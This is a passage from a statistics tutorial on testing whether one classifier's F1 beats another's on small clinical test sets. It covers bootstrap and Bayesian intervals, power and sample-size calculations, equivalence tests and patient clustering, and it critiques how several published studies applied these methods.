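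The calculation is fast because each resample requires drawing only eight counts, one for each cell of the joint table. *Significance Tests for Bizarre Measures in 2-Class Classification Tasks* (Keller, Mariethoz and Bengio, 2004) uses the same eight cells.

Bestgen cites 1,000 to 5,000 resamples as enough for a 95% interval, while *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends at least 15,000. With 1,000, the tail meant to hold 2.5% of the distribution could easily hold anything from 1.5% to 3.5%. With 15,000, the error is usually below a quarter of a percentage point, and the computation still takes almost no time here.

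In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* (Hammad and Rababah, 2026), the paired bootstrap detects a difference that comparing separate intervals would miss. The paper compares two ways of shortening Reddit posts to fit a language model, using 5,538 test posts about five mental health conditions. The macro-averaged F1 was 0.767 with one method and 0.790 with the other. The separate 95% intervals, 0.743 to 0.791 and 0.765 to 0.812, overlap for about half their length, but the paired interval for the gap, 0.006 to 0.041, excludes zero (p = 0.008).

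### Percentile and BCa intervals

Cutting off 2.5% at each end gives the percentile interval. It works well if the resampled gaps are spread symmetrically around the observed one. The BCa interval (short for bias-corrected and accelerated) adjusts the cut-off points when they are not. Its lower and upper ends are the percentiles

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))),

with z set to −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The bias correction z₀ is zero if half the resampled gaps fall below the observed gap. The acceleration a measures skewness, and it is zero if the notes' contributions to the gap are balanced. If both are zero, the formula gives back the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

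For A and B, a is 0.012 and z₀ is close to zero, so BCa uses roughly the 3rd and 98th percentiles, which moves the ends of the interval by less than 0.01.

BCa can matter more with skewed data, but a small test set gives little information about skewness. The value of 0.012 depends heavily on the one positive that only B finds, and would roughly triple without that note's contribution. Bestgen recommends BCa except for very small test sets, and *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* suggests making less than the full correction for skewness when samples are small. André and colleagues found better coverage with BCa, but for single scores rather than gaps. For a gap that depends on ten discordant notes, neither version is clearly better.

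### A bootstrap p-value needs a distribution centred on zero

A p-value is calculated assuming that the two models are equally good, but the bootstrap resamples come from a test set on which A leads by 0.08, so their gaps cluster around 0.08. The share of resamples with a gap at least as large as the observed one would be about 0.5 for almost any pair of models, so it can't be used as a p-value.

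The remedy is to shift the distribution so that it centres on zero. The version in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* subtracts the mean of the resampled values from each one, then counts how many shifted values are at least as far from zero as the observed difference. For A and B, these correspond to unshifted gaps at or below zero, or at or above about 0.16. Each group makes up about a tenth of the resamples, so the p-value is about 0.2.

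Some papers compute a p-value without the shift. *AdventML*, which predicts the temperatures that suit enzymes, takes the share of resamples in which each model scores higher, counts ties as half for each, and doubles the smaller share. This gives a p-value of 0.19 for A and B. The method is a reasonable approximation, since a p-value below 0.05 corresponds to a percentile interval that excludes zero, but it has the same weaknesses as that interval. *MicroRNA target gene prediction model based on input-feature dependency* uses the share of resamples in which the new model's lead in F1 is zero or less, and calls the test two-sided. Without the doubling, the test is one-sided and would give about 0.10 for A and B.

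### What goes wrong with few positives

Suppose a test set has 500 notes but only 3 positives. The chance that a resample contains none of them is (497/500)^500, or 4.9%. Recall is then undefined for both models. F1 is 0 for a model with any false alarms and undefined (0/0) for a model with none. Some programs drop such resamples and others record both scores as 0, which makes the gap 0. If one model leads in all the remaining resamples, the interval reaches zero only when the program records the 0s. Another 15% of resamples contain a single positive, so their F1 scores depend on one note.

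With 25 positives, resamples with no positives practically never occur, but cells of the joint table that hold very few notes still cause problems. The bootstrap can only reuse notes from the original set, and about 37% of resamples leave out the one positive that only B finds.

This can make weak evidence look significant. In the joint table with the largest possible overlap between A and B, the models disagree on only four notes and A is right on all four. B can never score higher than A in a resample, and the gap is zero only if the resample omits all four notes, which happens 1.8% of the time. Since that is less than 2.5%, the percentile interval excludes zero, although the exact p-value for this table is 0.125.

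*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the bootstrap has very high false positive rates in small samples and advised against using it with fewer than 50 observations. That study compared separate groups of training runs, so its threshold does not apply directly here. If it did, the sample size to compare with it would be closer to the 25 positives than to the 500 notes.

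Keller and colleagues tested the paired bootstrap for F1 on real documents, but their results are less conclusive than the paper suggests. They trained two text classifiers on Reuters news stories and calculated the share of bootstrap resamples of a 7,909-story test set in which one classifier beat the other. They then drew 1,000 new test sets of the same size from another 790,900 stories to see how often the same classifier had the higher F1.

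| Group of 21 news categories | Share of bootstrap resamples won | Share of fresh test sets won |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| Y | 54.2% | 69.1% |
| Z | 96.5% | 82.5% |

Keller and colleagues read this as overconfidence in X and Z, but the two columns would differ even if the bootstrap worked perfectly, because the first depends on how lucky the winner was on one test set. On a normal curve, 96.5% corresponds to a gap 1.81 standard errors above zero, and 82.5% to a gap 0.93 standard errors above zero. The difference of 0.88 standard errors is the largest of the three, and sampling variation could easily produce it.

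### Resampling positives and negatives separately

The stratified bootstrap avoids resamples with no positives by drawing 25 notes from the positives and 475 from the negatives, the same numbers as in the original test set. The interval then describes how the gap would vary across test sets with exactly that mix. Statisticians call this conditioning on the number of positives.

Stratifying is appropriate if the researchers searched until they had a fixed number of positives, as de Jesus and colleagues did for some variables, because repeating the study would give the same number again. If they drew notes at random, another sample might have had 18 positives or 32. The stratified interval leaves out that variation because it is calculated as if the condition's frequency were known. Resampling should normally follow the way the data were collected, but *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*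 lists fixing the sample sizes as a general exception.

Fixing the mix of positives and negatives makes almost no difference to the standard error of the gap between A and B. The delta method gives 0.0613 with the mix fixed and 0.0615 without. For model A's F1 alone, fixing the mix lowers the standard error from 0.062 to 0.060. A change in the number of positives moves both models' scores in the same direction, so most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

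When the test set has three positives, stratifying guarantees that F1 can be calculated but adds no information about patients. If both models find all three, both will have perfect recall in every resample. Stratifying also doesn't correct for a test set with a larger share of positives than the clinic sees.

### Significance tests on bootstrap replicates

Some researchers generate a thousand bootstrap scores for each model and run a t-test or a similar test on them. They can make the resulting p-value as small as they like by adding more resamples.

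The standard deviation of the resampled gaps already estimates the standard error of the gap. A t-test assumes that each value is a new, independent observation, so it divides that standard deviation by the square root of the number of values. With R resamples, the test statistic for A and B is about

t = 0.08 / (0.0615 / √R) = 1.3√R.

Ten resamples give a t of about 4.1 and a p-value of 0.003. A thousand give a t of about 41 and a far smaller p-value, even though the hospital has not labelled any more notes. The extra resamples only locate the centre of the bootstrap distribution more precisely, and that centre is already known to lie near 0.08, not at zero.

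The Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two separate groups of values, has the same fault. A randomly chosen bootstrap score for A is higher than one for B about 80% of the time. With 300 scores per model, the test places that result nearly 13 standard errors from chance. *Empirical methods for the validation of time-to-event mathematical models* similarly warns that adding more simulated patients, whose number has no natural limit, makes a test sensitive to negligible differences.

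*Multi-phase deep learning model for automated disease classification from cardiac cine MRI* explicitly reports a procedure that makes this error. The study drew 1,000 resamples of 50 cases and calculated F1, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for three models on each. It then ran one-sided paired t-tests, Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and permutation tests "on the bootstrap distributions". It lowered the significance level to 0.004 to allow for 12 comparisons, but this gives little protection, because a t-test on 1,000 resamples reaches that level when the gap is only about a twelfth of its real standard error. For two models like A and B, a gap of 0.005 would count as significant.

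In *MedSlice*, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2026) appear to have done something similar when they compared language models that find sections in clinical notes. They ran each model three times and bootstrapped each run 1,000 times "to obtain 3000 sets of metrics for evaluation". They then used a Friedman test to compare all the models by rank, and Wilcoxon tests to compare pairs of models.

Their main result probably holds, because the intervals are far apart. On the patient's recent clinical history, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.89 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.91), against 0.78 (0.75 to 0.81) for GPT-4o. But a test on 3,000 replicates would almost certainly also find a significant difference between that model and its 3-billion-parameter counterpart, which had an F1 of 0.88.

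### A Bayesian comparison of two F1 scores

The Bayesian interval for a single F1 score used a Dirichlet distribution over the four cells of one model's confusion matrix. Comparing two models on the same notes requires all eight cells of the joint table. A uniform prior adds one to each count:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 17 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 4 + 1 |
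| Negatives | 3 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 4 + 1 | 466 + 1 |

A program draws thousands of sets of eight proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with these parameters. Each set describes a possible population of notes and determines both models' true F1 scores. A has the higher score in about 87% of the draws, so the posterior probability that A is better is about 0.87. The middle 95% of the differences in F1 (A minus B) run from about −0.05 to 0.20.

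Drawing independently from a separate four-cell posterior for each model would be simpler, but it discards the pairing. For A and B, this lowers the probability to about 0.78.

The prior hardly affects the cell with 466 notes, but it has a large effect on the nearly empty ones. Adding one to each cell raises the count of positives that only A finds from 3 to 4 and the count that only B finds from 1 to 2, so A's advantage shrinks from threefold to twofold. Each model also gains two true positives, two misses and two false alarms, because each of these totals covers two cells. The adjusted counts therefore give F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.69, lower than the 0.78 and 0.70 from the four-cell prior.

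Smaller additions weaken the prior. The table shows the probability that A is better, for the original data and for the table in which A is right on all four discordant notes:

| Added to each cell | Original data (7 to 3) | Four discordant notes (4 to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

For the original data, the choice of prior changes the probability that B is better by a few percentage points. With four discordant notes, it changes that probability from 7% to under 1%. Two of the cells that favour B are then empty, so the amount the prior adds to them determines how likely B is to be ahead. Using a prior of one eighth means being nearly certain that a cell with no notes in the sample is almost empty in the population too, which four notes can't justify. A paper that reports such a probability should state the prior and show the result for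 at least one other prior.

### A paired experiment on accuracy

Bowyer and colleagues tested Bayesian intervals for the difference between two language models on the same questions, but only for accuracy. Their Bayesian model for F1 covers one language model at a time, so they did not test the eight-cell version.

They drew each model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1. To correlate the models' answers, they drew a pair of numbers for each question from two correlated normal distributions, one for each model, and counted a model as right if its number was above zero. The correlation varied between simulations and averaged one third. The test sets again had between 3 and 100 questions.

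The Bayesian analysis drew 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior. It weighted each combination by how likely the observed counts of questions that both models, only one or neither got right were under it, then resampled the combinations by weight. Its intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, while normal-curve and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference far too rarely in small samples. A Bayesian analysis that treated the two models as independent also worked tolerably, but gave wider intervals.

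Like their F1 simulation, this one favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true values from that method's prior. It also provides little evidence about models with similar accuracy, because two accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by about 33 percentage points on average, while A and B differ by 0.8.

In more relevant simulations in the paper's appendix, Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. As the samples grew, coverage of the paired Bayesian intervals approached the target at least as quickly as coverage of the paired normal-curve intervals. The two methods had very similar coverage when the models' true accuracies were set equal, and the Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the true difference increased. These results support the Bayesian method as a safe choice for accuracy, but give no strong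 reason to expect a large improvement when two good models are nearly equal. The comparison has not been tested for F1 with rare positives.

### Intervals, p-values and posterior probabilities

Bestgen argues that papers comparing language systems should report intervals for the difference instead of rankings or significance tests. Intervals keep readers focused on the size of the difference, while p-values tend to lead them to divide results into significant and not significant.

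In one of Bestgen's examples, five systems classified opinions in laptop reviews. One system was significantly more accurate than another, by almost 0.05. The interval for the difference ran from 0.013 to 0.08, so the improvement could be substantial or barely worth having, which the significance test alone would not show. Bestgen concludes that the better system needs testing on new data.

The second example shows how unstable p-values can be. Bestgen removed components one at a time from a system that rates the intensity of emotion in tweets, and repeated the cross-validation 20 times with different random splits. In three of the six comparisons for joy, between three and seven of the 20 runs gave a significant result. The p-values in one of these three comparisons ranged from 0.03 to 0.98. The observed differences in all three never exceeded 0.018, so someone reading the intervals would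 have called the difference small every time.

Intervals also let readers catch mistakes. *Hybrid artificial intelligence framework for patient emotion recognition in dentistry* compares seven pairs of models with the paired bootstrap, and every interval for the gap in macro-F1 includes zero. For one pair the gap is 0.01, the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.035, and the stated p-value is 0.1. An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 0.013 and a p-value of about 0.4, so one of the figures must be wrong.

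Bestgen goes too far in seeing no need to adjust intervals when a study makes many comparisons. If researchers compare dozens of models and highlight the largest gap, the interval for that gap will tend to be too high, just as its p-value will tend to be too low.

The best evidence for p-values comes from an experiment by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which O'Connor's lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018) reproduce. They treated 24,000 English sentences as the whole population, so they knew which of any two grammar-analysis programs truly had the higher F1. They then drew test sets of 1,600 sentences and ran bootstrap tests on thousands of pairs of programs. In 942 cases the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 92% of those the program that led on the test set was truly better.

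That figure depends on the mix of programs, and would be lower if most pairs were nearly equal. It also applies only to text like that in the test set. Among pairs with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06 on one section of newspaper text, the program that led on that section also led on two other sections of the same newspaper 83% and 71% of the time. On a broader collection of text, it led only 48% of the time. A model's lead on one hospital's test set may likewise not hold at another hospital.

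Another advantage of p-values for very small test sets is that an exact randomization test keeps its false rejection rate at or below 5% however few positives there are, as long as the models are exchangeable. Bootstrap intervals and posterior probabilities don't offer this guarantee, and the example with four discordant notes shows why it matters.

A posterior probability is most useful when someone has to choose a model now. If A and B cost the same, a hospital should pick A at a probability of 0.87, and a p-value of 0.19 is no reason to pick B. With the uniform prior, the same draws give a probability of about 0.6 that A is better by more than 0.05, and about 0.03 that B is better by more than 0.05. If switching to A would be expensive, the 0.6 is more relevant than the 0.87, which includes leads of any size.

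## How many positives a given gap needs

None of the methods so far can rule out chance as the reason for the gap of 0.08 between models A and B, but the test set is too small for this to count as evidence against a real difference. If A's F1 really is 0.08 higher across the whole population of notes, the paired large-sample test would reach significance on only about 26% of test sets with 25 positives. This percentage is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which takes far more positives.

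### From the standard error to the number of positives

An observed gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. The smallest true gap that a test set can detect with 80% power, often called the minimum detectable effect, is therefore 2.80 standard errors.

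For A and B, the paired standard error is 0.0615, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.17. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, which gives

S = 25 × (2.80 × 0.0615 / gap)².

| True gap in F1 | Positives for 80% power | Notes, if 5% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 29 | 580 |
| 0.08 | 116 | 2,300 |
| 0.04 | 460 | 9,300 |
| 0.02 | 1,850 | 37,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of positives needed. At 15 to 20 minutes per record, a clinician would need roughly 600 to 800 hours to label enough notes for a gap of 0.08, and more than 9,000 hours for a gap of 0.02.

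These figures assume that the notes are independent, that the normal approximation holds, and that the models would disagree as often, and in the same way, on a larger test set. The last assumption is the weakest because it rests on only ten discordant notes. With the same two F1 scores, a gap of 0.08 could need anywhere from 50 positives, if the models' answers overlap as much as possible, to 309, if they overlap as little as possible. Two models whose F1 scores differ by only 0.02 may be versions of the same model and disagree less often than A and B. If they disagreed a quarter as often, roughly 500 positives would be enough.

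For tests without a simple power formula, such as the randomization test, power has to be estimated by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure. For F1, researchers would assume a probability for each of the eight cells of the joint table, draw thousands of test sets of the planned size, and run the test on each one. The power is the share of simulated test sets that give a significant result in the right direction.

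The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. Card and colleagues suggest taking them from validation data, the labelled items that developers use while building a model. For pairs of systems on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, agreement rates and accuracy gaps on the validation data each had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test data. A hospital's development notes could serve the same purpose, unless the developers tuned one of the models on them. A small pilot is riskier because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, it can understate the variance and make too small a test set look large enough.

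Researchers can also calculate the smallest detectable difference for an existing test set. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, reports this difference in mean score for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of its nine models. The values range from 0.008 on PatientInstruct to 0.087 on N2C2. *MedHELM* concludes in its appendix that these values support the significance of the differences between the models, but whether they do depends on the size of each observed difference. For a typical pair on N2C2, a true difference of 0.05 would reach significance only about 36% of the time.

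Measuring one model's F1 precisely requires a separate sample size calculation from detecting a gap between two models. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many patients a study needs for a 95% interval of a chosen width. For its example model, which predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, an interval 0.1 wide needs 172 or 234 positives, depending on the cut-off for flagging a patient. The paper's covariance formula appears to contain an extra term for true negatives. Without it, the figures would be about 155 and 170. Model A would need 148 positives for an interval 0.1 wide, more than the 116 needed to detect a gap of 0.08 between A and B.

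### Planning for accuracy or recall

Researchers who plan to use McNemar's test, which compares accuracy, need two figures: the share of notes on which exactly one model is right, p_disc, and the difference in accuracy, p_diff. The usual formula, which Connor published in 1987 and Zarathu provides as R code, is

N = (1.96 √p_disc + 0.84 √(p_disc − p_diff²))² / p_diff².

A and B disagree on 2% of notes and differ in accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so the formula gives about 2,450 notes, including about 123 positives. That is close to the requirement for F1 because A leads on both measures.

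The formula applies to the uncorrected chi-squared version of the test. When Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions at a difference of 15 percentage points, the exact version needed about 10% more pairs on average.

For recall, the formula gives the number of positives needed, and dividing that by the share of notes that are positive gives the total number of notes. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* does this with a similar formula by Miettinen. A and B disagree on 4 of the 25 positives (16%), and their recall differs by 0.08. With these values, Miettinen's formula gives 185 positives and Connor's gives 194. According to SAS, whose statistical software offers both, Miettinen's tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the sample size.

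A gap of 0.08 in recall therefore takes more positives to detect than the same gap in F1, because B's extra false alarms also count as evidence in the F1 test. If B had the same precision as A but lower recall, the F1 gap would be about half as large and harder to detect.

Before any data exist, the likely range of disagreement between the two models is wide. The same paper takes the difference in recall as the lower limit and the disagreement rate for two unrelated models as the upper limit. For recalls of 0.80 and 0.72, these limits are 8% and 37%, and Miettinen's formula gives 70 positives at the lower limit and 446 at the upper.

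### psF1, a power calculation for F1

Hsu and colleagues developed psF1, a free R package that calculates power for F1 without simulation. It treats the numbers of positives and negatives as fixed. Each positive has the same chance of being found, equal to the model's recall, and each negative has the same chance of raising a false alarm, so the numbers of true positives and false alarms follow binomial distributions. The program sets the false-alarm rate so that the expected F1 matches the recall and precision the user specifies.

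psF1 lists every possible combination of true and false positives, with its F1 score and probability, to get the distribution of one model's score. It then combines two such distributions to get the distribution of the gap. To test an observed gap, it assigns both models the average of their recalls and the average of their precisions, then adds up the probabilities of all gaps at least as extreme. To calculate power, it finds which gaps would be significant and adds up their probabilities under the two models' assumed recalls and precisions. For large samples, it uses a normal approximation.

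In one set of simulations, Hsu and colleagues compared a model with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80 (F1 of 0.615) with another that had 0.60 and 0.90 (F1 of 0.720). The table shows how often each test detected the difference:

| Positives | All items | psF1 | Permutation test | Takahashi test with covariance set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.612 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.465 | 0.446 | 0.222 |
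| 20 | 50 | 0.259 | 0.246 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.115 |

With 20 positives, a significance test will usually fail to detect even a gap of more than 0.10. Its power is lower with 1,000 items than with 50, although the expected numbers of true and false positives are the same, because the number of false positives varies more. The first model should produce 16 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 4.0 with 980 negatives and 2.7 with 30.

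The low power in the last column comes from leaving out the covariance. The simulated models' mistakes are unrelated, but their F1 scores are still correlated because both models are tested on the same mix of items. With the covariance restored, the Takahashi test (the paired large-sample test for F1) has a power of about 0.86 with 100 positives, and about 0.48, 0.27 and 0.21 in the other three rows. psF1 has no real advantage over it on these figures.

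The permutation test also almost matches psF1, so psF1's main benefit is calculating power quickly. Its power estimates for the four rows were 0.850, 0.466, 0.258 and 0.206, all close to the simulated values.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that psF1's assumption of independent answers may fail, especially if one model is an improved version of the other. If answers are independent, detecting a gap of 0.08 between A and B would take about 255 positives instead of 116. Researchers who don't know how often their models disagree could plan for the larger number to be cautious.

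Very large gaps need few positives, though two good language models will rarely differ that much. Hsu and colleagues reanalysed a study of 15,841 pregnancies with 38 cases of Down's syndrome. A test of fetal DNA in the mother's blood raised 9 false alarms and had an F1 of 0.894, while standard screening raised 854 and had an F1 of 0.065. By their calculation, a tenth of the pregnancies, with four cases, would have given 98% power at a significance level of 0.001. Most of the evidence comes from the difference in false alarms.

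### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

General benchmarks for language models often have thousands of questions, but the gaps between neighbouring models are small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether public leaderboards have enough questions for the gaps they display. The measure is a resolution ratio,

q = N / N\*,

where N is the number of questions and N\* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A pair of models counts as unresolved if q is below 1. For A and B, using F1, q is 500 / 2,317, or 0.22.

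Kotawala compared five models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving 40 pairs. Eleven were unresolved: all seven with an accuracy gap of 2 percentage points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

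The MMLU-Pro results also show that the size of a gap is not enough to plan a test set, because the number of questions needed depends heavily on how often the two models disagree. The second and third models differed by 1.73 points and disagreed on 360 questions, so 778 questions would have been enough to detect their gap. The fifth and sixth differed by 1.88 points but disagreed on 3,134 questions, so detecting their gap would have taken 5,787, about seven times as many.

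Kotawala reports that paired planning needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired formula, and attributes the unpaired formula to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The saving is real, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired and subtracts the covariance between the two models. In Miller's example, it gives 969 questions for a gap of 3 points.

Some common power calculators give the sample size for each of two separate groups. Multiplying that figure by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives too few questions, because this shortcut includes the variance of only one model. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 questions, about half the correct 1,028.

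An unresolved gap can still be significant. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a gap of 2.80 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.005, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.5. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro had a p-value of 0.007 but were unresolved, because resolving a gap of that size needed 13,086 questions. Kotawala notes that the ratio does not overturn a significant result and that a low ratio does not show that two models are equal.

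### Small test sets exaggerate significant gaps

With 25 positives and a standard error of 0.0615, an observed gap between A and B has to exceed 0.12 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.04, any significant result in A's favour must be at least three times too large. The table shows what to expect from many test sets of this size:

| True gap | Power | Average significant gap | Exaggeration | Significant results that favour the wrong model |
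|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 0.15 | 7.3 times | 18% |
| 0.04 | 10% | 0.15 | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 0.08 | 26% | 0.16 | 2.0 times | 0.2% |
| 0.16 | 74% | 0.19 | 1.2 times | almost none |

The average significant gap is nearly the same in the first three rows, so it is a poor guide to the true gap. With 116 positives and a true gap of 0.08, the average significant gap would be about 0.09.

Statisticians call the exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Card and colleagues give an example in which two models are compared on accuracy over 500 items and agree on 90% of them. If the true difference is 2 percentage points, McNemar's test has about 25% power, and the significant differences average about 4 points. With 2,000 items, the power is close to 80% and the exaggeration is only about 10%.

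They also compared the improvements researchers had claimed on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, with the smallest differences the tests could detect with 80% power. On one test, MRPC, the claimed improvements averaged 0.63 points, while the smallest detectable difference was 1.62. Anyone who reports only the significant results from such a test set will mostly report gaps that chance has enlarged. Selecting for significance also centres the interval for the gap too far from zero.

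### Power calculated from the observed gap

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power for the gap they observed. For A and B, this gives the 26% at the start of this section. As a statement about a true gap of 0.08, the figure is correct, but it can't help to interpret the p-value of 0.19, because it follows from the p-value alone. The calculation is

observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96),

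where z is the gap divided by its standard error and Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. (A tiny contribution from the opposite tail is left out.) Every study with a p-value of 0.19 from this test has an observed power of 26%, whether it used 50 notes or 50,000. A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%, so a non-significant result always gives less than about 50%. Card and colleagues advise against the calculation for this reason, and Kotawala notes that the resolution ratio for a single pair likewise adds no information to the p-value.

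The required sample size is also uncertain because it is calculated from the observed gap, which is only an estimate. The 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from −0.04 to 0.20. Detecting a true gap of 0.20 would take only 19 positives, while detecting one of 0.01 would take more than 7,000. Researchers can use the figure of 116 if 0.08 is the smallest gap they care about, but the number needed to settle which of A and B is better depends on the true gap, which is unknown.

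*Multimodal deep learning model integrating electronic medical records and CT images*, a study of gallbladder cancer, justified its sample size with a power calculation based on the observed accuracies. On 60 test cases, the new model got 56 right (93.33%) and the best competitor got 52 (86.67%). With a lead of four cases, the exact McNemar p-value is at least 0.125 no matter how the two models' errors overlap, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level, and a power calculation cannot change that.

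A more careful study had problems because its pilot was small. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, compared how accurately language models diagnosed patients in an emergency intensive care unit. In a pilot with 30 patients, the specialised model Qiyuan was right in 72% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 54%. They took this 18-percentage-point gap as the smallest that mattered clinically and calculated that they needed 156 patients, allowing for six comparisons among four models.

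In the pilot, Qiyuan alone was right for seven of the 30 patients and GPT-5.1 alone for four, which is a gap of 10 points, not 18. For a gap of that size, Connor's formula gives about 440 patients. In the full study of 184 patients, Qiyuan was right for 118 and GPT-5.1 for 109, a gap of 4.9 points. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 1,800 patients if the models disagreed as often as in the pilot.

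Zheng and colleagues nevertheless cite a post hoc power of 86.2% as confirmation that the study was large enough. The difference between Qiyuan and GPT-5.1 was not significant, so that figure must refer to a larger gap than the one observed. It does not show that the study could have detected a difference of 5 points.

### Showing that two models perform alike

Because the test found no significant difference, the study concludes that Qiyuan "performed comparably" to GPT-5.1. That claim needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The null hypothesis becomes that the models differ by at least a chosen margin, and the data must be strong enough to reject it.

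The standard method for showing equivalence uses two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level. One tests the hypothesis that A is better than B by at least the margin, and the other tests the reverse. Researchers can claim equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

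For A and B, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18, so we cannot conclude that the models are within 0.05 of each other. The interval extends 0.10 to each side of the observed gap, so even two identical F1 scores would have failed the equivalence test. With identical scores, passing it takes just over 100 positives.

Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more data than detecting a moderate difference between them. Suppose two models have the same F1 score in the population and disagree as often as A and B. To show with 80% power that they are within 0.05 of each other, researchers would need about 324 positives, or 6,500 notes. For a margin of 0.02, they would need about 2,000 positives.

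A non-inferiority test needs fewer positives than an equivalence test because it runs only one of the two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.05 and equal true scores, it needs about 234 positives. If the tested model is truly 0.03 worse, the distance to the margin is only 0.02, and the number rises to about 1,460.

The result of either test depends on the margin, which needs a clinical justification. If Qiyuan and GPT-5.1 disagreed as often in the full study as in the pilot, the 90% interval for their gap runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points. That would pass an equivalence test that used the 18-point difference Zheng and colleagues planned for as its margin, but a margin that wide would allow one model to misdiagnose 17 more patients per hundred. With a 5-point margin, the data would support the claim that Qiyuan is less than 5 points worse than GPT-5.1, but not that the two are equivalent.

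A non-inferiority margin is harder to justify for F1 than for recall, because different errors can lower F1 by the same amount. Model A's F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 if it missed two more patients, and to about the same level if it raised three more false alarms. Where missed patients matter most, a margin for recall is easier to defend, although the test then uses only the positives.

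## Repeated patients, repeated runs and wrong labels

A test set would need about 116 positives to give a good chance of confirming a true gap of 0.08 between models A and B. That figure assumes the notes are independent, but one patient can have dozens of notes, and clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. A model that misreads a passage will probably misread its copies too, and every formula so far would treat each copy as new evidence.

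### Several notes from one patient

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike results are within a cluster. It is 0 when two notes from the same patient are no more alike than notes from different patients, and 1 when they always give the same result. If each patient contributes m notes, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

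design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* recommends this formula for planning clinical studies. If the 25 positives come from 10 patients, so that m averages 2.5, and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 1.75. The 25 positives then carry as much information as about 14 independent ones (25 / 1.75). With an ICC of 1, they would count as 10. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters as the members of each cluster become more alike.

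For A and B, a design effect of 1.75 would raise the standard error of the gap from 0.061 to 0.081 and the p-value from 0.19 to 0.33. Uneven numbers of notes per patient increase the design effect further. If one patient had 16 of the positives and nine patients had one each, the 25 positives would count as about four independent ones.

The relevant ICC is for the difference between the two models. A passage that both models get wrong barely affects the gap, however many copies there are. Researchers rarely know this ICC in advance, but they don't need it once they have the data, because they can add up each patient's contributions to the gap and then square each total.

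Suppose the three positives that only A finds are copies of one passage in one patient's notes, and every other note comes from a different patient. Each of the three contributes 0.0224 to the gap. Squaring these contributions separately adds 0.0015 to the variance, while squaring their sum adds 0.0045. The standard error rises to 0.082, and the p-value is again 0.33. Without that patient, the F1 scores would be 0.773 and 0.766, so nearly all of A's lead comes from one person.

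*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tests whether language models take account of mutations that make a cancer drug ineffective. Cases that involve the same gene are related, so the paper runs a similar check, recalculating its results with each gene's cases left out in turn.

### Resampling and swapping whole patients

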